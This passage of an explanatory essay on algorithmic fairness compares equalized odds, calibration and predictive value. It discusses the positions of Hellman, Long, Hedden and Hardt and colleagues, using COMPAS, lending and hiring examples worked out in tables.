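Equal predictive value comes from a different theory, luck egalitarianism, which compares people by their rank within their own group. It would treat the best-educated woman among the applicants like the best-educated man, even if she had five years of education and he had seven. Deriving equal predictive value also requires assuming that people are responsible for their predicted risk rather than for what actually happens. The law treats drunk drivers this way, punishing even those who get home safely, because whether a drunk driver has an accident is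 largely luck.

On this account, the impossibility theorem is less troubling, because it shows a conflict between moral assumptions that rarely fit the same situation. The conference paper *Fair equality of chances* similarly bases the choice of statistical criterion on a prior decision about what makes two people equal for the purpose at hand.

Even if repayers are equally deserving, equalized odds covers only part of what many people mean by equal opportunity. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, discusses a stronger principle, which also requires that everyone has had enough opportunity to develop the necessary qualifications. If group B has fewer good borrowers because its members went to worse schools, a lender can satisfy equalized odds without doing anything about the difference in schooling.

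Hellman (2020) defends error rates more cautiously in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She recommends looking at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which shows what kind of mistake a tool tends to make. With ProPublica's cutoff for COMPAS, the ratio was 1.60 for black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, so mistakes were more often harsh for black defendants and lenient for white defendants.

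Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. Babic and Johnson King took a similar position in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and that unequal ratios are initial evidence that the decision maker doesn't.

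### One threshold, different risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that it is often a mistake to treat unequal error rates as a sign that something is wrong with an algorithm or its data, because error rates also depend on how risk is distributed in each group.

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves everyone above 0.5. It has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

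| Chance of repaying | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Approve | 50 | 20 |
| 0.6 | Approve | 30 | 30 |
| 0.3 | Refuse | 20 | 50 |

In group A, 69 people would repay, and the lender approves 63 of them. In group B, 51 would repay, and it approves 36. The true positive rates are 0.91 and 0.71. The false positive rates are 17/31 = 0.55 and 14/49 = 0.29, so the fairness gap is 0.26. Hellman's ratio is 6.3 in group A and 0.97 in group B. Yet any two applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision.

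To raise group B's true positive rate to 0.91, the lender would have to approve about 35 of the 50 people in group B who have a 0.3 chance of repaying, and about 25 of those 35 would default. It would still refuse people in group A who have the same chance of repaying.

The error rates can also change when no one is treated differently. If another 100 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying joined group B, its true positive rate would rise from 0.71 to 0.89, even though the original applicants would get the same decisions as before. This is the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates depend partly on people far from the threshold, whose decisions were never in doubt. Corbett-Davies and Goel think fairness concerns people close to the threshold, so the least promising applicant the lender approves should be equally promising in each group.

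This argument is convincing if the chances in the table are facts about the applicants, but an estimated chance also depends on what information the lender collects. Suppose the lender collects detailed financial records for group A but knows only that applicants in group B live in a neighborhood where 45% of people repay. Everyone in group B gets a score of 0.45. The scores are calibrated and the threshold of 0.5 is the same for all, yet the lender refuses the whole group. Group B's true positive rate is therefore zero, so comparing error rates exposes the problem, while checking calibration and thresholds does not.

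The objection shows that a gap in error rates can have an innocent explanation. Whether a particular gap does depends on why the lender's information separates good borrowers from bad ones better in one group than in another.

### The teacher with two classes

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. In his view, what matters is whether the decision maker sets appropriate thresholds. In a simple model of bail, a judge should detain a defendant if the chance of rearrest is above

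(harm of needless detention)/(harm of needless detention + harm of wrongful release)

If needless detention is four times as harmful as wrongful release, the threshold is 0.8. Long accepts that groups may need different thresholds. For example, detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which would justify a higher threshold for them. But the formula doesn't contain the base rate. Requiring equal false positive rates would make the threshold depend on it, even if errors were equally harmful in both groups.

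His main example is a teacher who grades two classes. In class 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In class 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in class 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in class 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of her Bs are correct in each class. But in class 1, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in class 2 (40%).

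Filbert, one of those four, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his class. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in class 1, since a B would have been just as likely to be wrong there. If the teacher had graded class 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, Filbert should even prefer class 2. Class 1 would still have the lower false positive rate, at 15%, but a B there would have a 25% chance of being wrong.

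Long uses this to argue more generally that if a gap gives nobody a reason to prefer being in another group, nobody can complain of unfair treatment because of it, so the gap alone doesn't make the procedure unfair.

The example doesn't settle whether Filbert's complaint is justified, because the same counts could have arisen in different ways. A teacher who was equally likely to misjudge any A paper, and equally likely to recognize any B paper, would have equal error rates in both classes, and her Bs would be less reliable in class 1. Long's numbers therefore need another explanation. Perhaps the A papers in class 2 happened to be closer to the borderline. In that case Filbert's paper would have got the same B in either class, and Long is right. Or perhaps the teacher expected weaker work from class 2 and read its papers less generously. Then Filbert would have had a better chance in class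 1, and his complaint is justified.

Long also suggests that people confuse equalized odds with a fair lottery. If an organizer knows that 150 people qualify for a trip and has to leave 30 behind, each of the 150 should have the same 20% chance of staying at home. But a lender doesn't know who would repay, so it can give repayers equal chances only by treating some applicants with the same apparent risk differently. A defender of equalized odds can reply that fairness may require something that nobody can be sure of achieving. For example, an innocent defendant has a claim to acquittal even though the court can't know who is innocent.

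A program that used COMPAS scores to give money to defendants at high risk of rearrest would be a harder case for supporters of equal error rates. Black defendants would get money more often than white defendants, even among those who would not be rearrested. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got paid. A consistent supporter of equal error rates has to accept this result. Anyone who supports them only because they help a disadvantaged group can't accept it, and probably needs a principle based directly on disadvantage.

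Long doesn't claim that false positive rates are irrelevant to policy. If a large share of the harmless people in a community are in jail, the damage to families and neighborhoods may grow faster than the number of detainees. Each further mistake would then do more harm in that community, which would justify a higher threshold there.

### People, coins and rooms

Base rates differ in both the lending and grading examples, so these examples don't show whether the same problem can arise when base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructed a case where they are equal. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

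Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and because no other method could be expected to predict better. He assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
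| True positive rate | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The fairness gap is 0.30. Most coins in room A have a clear tendency, while every coin in room B is close to even, so the algorithm makes more mistakes about room B. Hedden checked eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this algorithm violates all except calibration within groups. Since a perfectly fair algorithm can violate the other ten, he concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

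The example would also work with any calibrated algorithm that predicts, say, loan defaults, if the applicants were sent to two rooms at random. Error rates might then differ between the rooms, but nobody would have suffered because of their room. The coin predictions have no consequences, but Hedden argues that if people won or lost money according to their prediction, they would still not be victims of unfair treatment because of their room.

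Random assignment limits what the example can show about real groups. With 20 people in each room, chance can easily give the rooms different mixes of coins. With thousands in each room, the mixes would be almost identical and the gap would nearly vanish. A large gap between two large social groups therefore needs some other explanation, which may or may not involve unfairness. Hedden says that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, and that race, unlike a room number, affects people's lives and has been a basis of oppression. He also accepts that violating one of the ten criteria can be initial evidence of unfairness.

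Another reply is to revise equalized odds so that it compares people who were equally qualified when the decision was made. In Hedden's example, the standard version compares people whose coins landed the same way, which is partly luck. The revised version compares people whose coins have the same bias, and the algorithm passes because it treats them identically in both rooms. For loans, the revised version compares people with the same real tendency to repay. A lender would still fail if reliable people in group B looked riskier than equally reliable people in group A, for instance because they had fewer chances to build a credit record.

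This version keeps the main idea and avoids the counterexample, but it is much harder to test. Nobody can observe a person's real tendency to repay, so the eight counts of decisions and outcomes are no longer enough to tell whether a lender meets the criterion. The criterion can still conflict with calibration if group membership carries information about risk that the lender's other evidence doesn't.

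Calibration is also disputed. Hedden supports it because a score should be equally good evidence about members of any group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hu objected in 2025 that a score can be calibrated for black and white people and still be miscalibrated for other groups to which the same people belong, a problem that only a perfectly accurate score would avoid.

### Comparing matched people

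Both sides might agree more often if they compared groups with a similar mix of people, as Fabian Beigang's *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023) proposed. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as matching members of the two groups who are alike in other respects and calculating the fairness measures only for them. With perfect matching, a fair system should satisfy both equalized odds and equal predictive value, and an unfair one should violate both to the same extent.

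Honenberger and colleagues tried this on COMPAS records from Broward County. In one version, they paired black and white defendants with the same sex, age, charge and number of earlier offenses. In another, they used broad categories for age and earlier offenses.

| Gap between black and white defendants | All records | Exact matching | Matching by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
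| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Exact matching removed well over half of both error-rate gaps, which suggests that much of the difference came from the mix of defendants. But it didn't remove them entirely, and black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every version of the data. The matched sample is also unusual, because it includes some records up to seven times and 38% of its members are under 25, compared with 21% of all defendants.

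Whether matching gives a better measure of fairness depends on which characteristics are matched. If police arrest black people more often for the same behavior, a black and a white defendant with two earlier offenses on record may have behaved quite differently. Matching them would hide part of the unfairness. Choosing the characteristics means deciding what people should have to answer for, a moral question that Heidari and colleagues' concept of effort also raises.

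### Different causes, identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues anticipated much of this dispute in their 2016 paper, which describes two situations that look very different morally but produce exactly the same scores, groups and outcomes. For this example only, they code the two groups, each half of the population, as A = 1 and A = −1, and the outcomes as Y = 1 and Y = −1. In a lending version, 88% of the group with A = 1 repay, compared with 12% of the other group.

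In Scenario I, the lender knows two things about each applicant. One is a measure of financial activity, which equals Y plus random noise and so has the same relationship to repayment in both groups. The other is the profession of the applicant's great-great-grandfather, which reveals the group and says nothing more about repayment. The most accurate score is

financial activity + A

Applicants gain or lose a point because of their ancestry, which looks like profiling.

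In Scenario II, the lender uses only income. Income is higher on average in the group with A = 1, and it alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score is therefore income itself, and using it doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

With suitable numbers for income, the two scores have the same joint distribution with group and outcome. If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, both scenarios give the following results.

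| | Group with A = 1 | Group with A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.977 | 0.500 |
| False positive rate | 0.500 | 0.023 |

The correction for equalized odds, subtracting A from the score, is also the same in both scenarios. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159, and the overall error rate doubles from 8% to 16%. The correction stops the lender from using ancestry in Scenario I, but in Scenario II it introduces different income requirements for the two groups, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

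An auditor who sees only decisions, groups and outcomes can't tell which scenario is real. The applicants' features don't help either, unless the auditor knows what they mean and how they affect one another. The same limit applies to demographic parity, predictive value and any other test based only on these statistics.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that a test for equalized odds can't prove that a system is fair or unfair. They recommend using the criterion to find and measure possible problems, which people who know the field then have to investigate. This is close to Hellman's and Hedden's views on error rates as evidence, although Hardt and colleagues also think that equalizing the rates is often reasonable.

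### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome Y, so a biased record of Y can distort the comparison, by an amount that depends on the kind of bias.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on managers' ratings of 1,000 workers from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group are good workers, and a skills test identifies them perfectly. The managers rate everyone correctly, except that they give bad ratings to a random 60 of the 100 good workers in group B. A model trained only to match the ratings will reject everyone in group B, because only 40% of the group B workers who pass the test have a good rating.

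Requiring equal opportunity fixes this. The best model that meets the requirement hires everyone who passes the test, in both groups. Its decisions differ from the ratings in 60 cases, compared with 540 if it hired nobody. The requirement works because the 40 workers with good ratings are a random sample of the good workers in group B, so the true positive rate measured on them is correct.

Full equalized odds doesn't work here. In group B, 160 people have bad ratings and the right model hires 60 of them, so the measured false positive rate is 0.375, compared with zero in group A. To match the two rates with the fewest contradictions, the company would also have to hire about 188 people in group A who failed the test.

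A fairness constraint can recover the right decisions from biased records only if those decisions satisfy the constraint themselves and the mistakes in the records don't affect the rates that the constraint compares. The second condition could fail if, for example, managers mainly underrated good workers with a foreign accent and the model could detect the accent. The workers with good ratings would then no longer be a random sample of the good workers.

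The COMPAS data record arrests, but judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Suppose police catch every black defendant who reoffends but only 80% of the white defendants who do, and COMPAS scores the white reoffenders they miss like the ones they catch. The true false positive rate for white defendants would then be about 18% instead of 23.5%, so the gap between black and white defendants would be larger than ProPublica measured. The positive predictive value for white defendants would be 74% instead of 59%, well above the 63% for black defendants. Long considers biased arrest data a serious problem for this reason. He would treat the bias as a form of miscalibration and correct it, which he distinguishes from equalizing the error rates.

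Accurate records can also reflect an unjust society. If discrimination made people in group B poorer, and poorer people default more, the defaults are real, and neither equalized odds nor calibration specifies what a lender should do about their cause. Hedden thinks the best response is sometimes to leave the prediction alone and change something else, such as the tax system or how people use the prediction. He compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, likewise separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. But a lender or a court can change its own decisions much more easily than it can change the tax system.

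### Equality that makes people worse off

Equalizing error rates can mean treating one group better or treating another worse. Philosophers call the second levelling down. In the extreme case, a lender equalizes error rates by refusing everybody. In the credit score study, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in all four groups. Members of a disadvantaged group may care more about how many of them get loans than about how their group compares with others.

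Heidari and colleagues describe a common answer to this, the max-min rule, which allows inequality whenever it benefits the worst-off group. They propose maximizing that group's average benefit while limiting the total error. In the example of the original 1,200 loan applicants, the benefit could be a repayer's chance of approval, with at most 260 errors allowed. The lender would then keep all of the model's approvals and also approve a random quarter of the group B applicants the model refuses.

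| | Original model | Equalized odds | Max-min, up to 260 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, group B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| False positive rate, group A | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate, group B | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Expected errors | 240 | 308 | 260 |

Under the max-min rule, good borrowers in both groups do better than under equalized odds, and the lender makes fewer mistakes. But the lender also lends to 39 defaulters in group B instead of 12. If a default seriously harms the borrower, group B may not be better off overall. The max-min rule therefore depends on a careful definition of benefit, which equalized odds doesn't need because it compares only error rates.

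The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes a different test that Lazar and Stone suggested in 2023. Under this test, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Making the model less accurate for the advantaged group would not satisfy the test, because the model could still be improved for the disadvantaged group.

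Hardt and colleagues reply that decision makers should invest in better features and more data first, and adjust decisions afterwards only when that is no longer an option. The advice is sensible, but equalized odds alone doesn't enforce it. A lender that equalizes error rates by making more errors for one group passes the test just as well as one that improves its predictions.

### What the law asks

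Anti-discrimination law generally doesn't require equal error rates. The US four-fifths guideline concerns only selection rates. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it doesn't need reliable data on true outcomes. US constitutional law can also make equal error rates harder to achieve because it generally disfavors racial classifications. Hellman argues that developers overestimate this obstacle. In her view, an algorithm could lawfully use race to decide which other facts to consider, for example if unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. This could make the predictions more accurate and reduce the difference in error rates. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring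 and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it sets no maximum difference in error rates.
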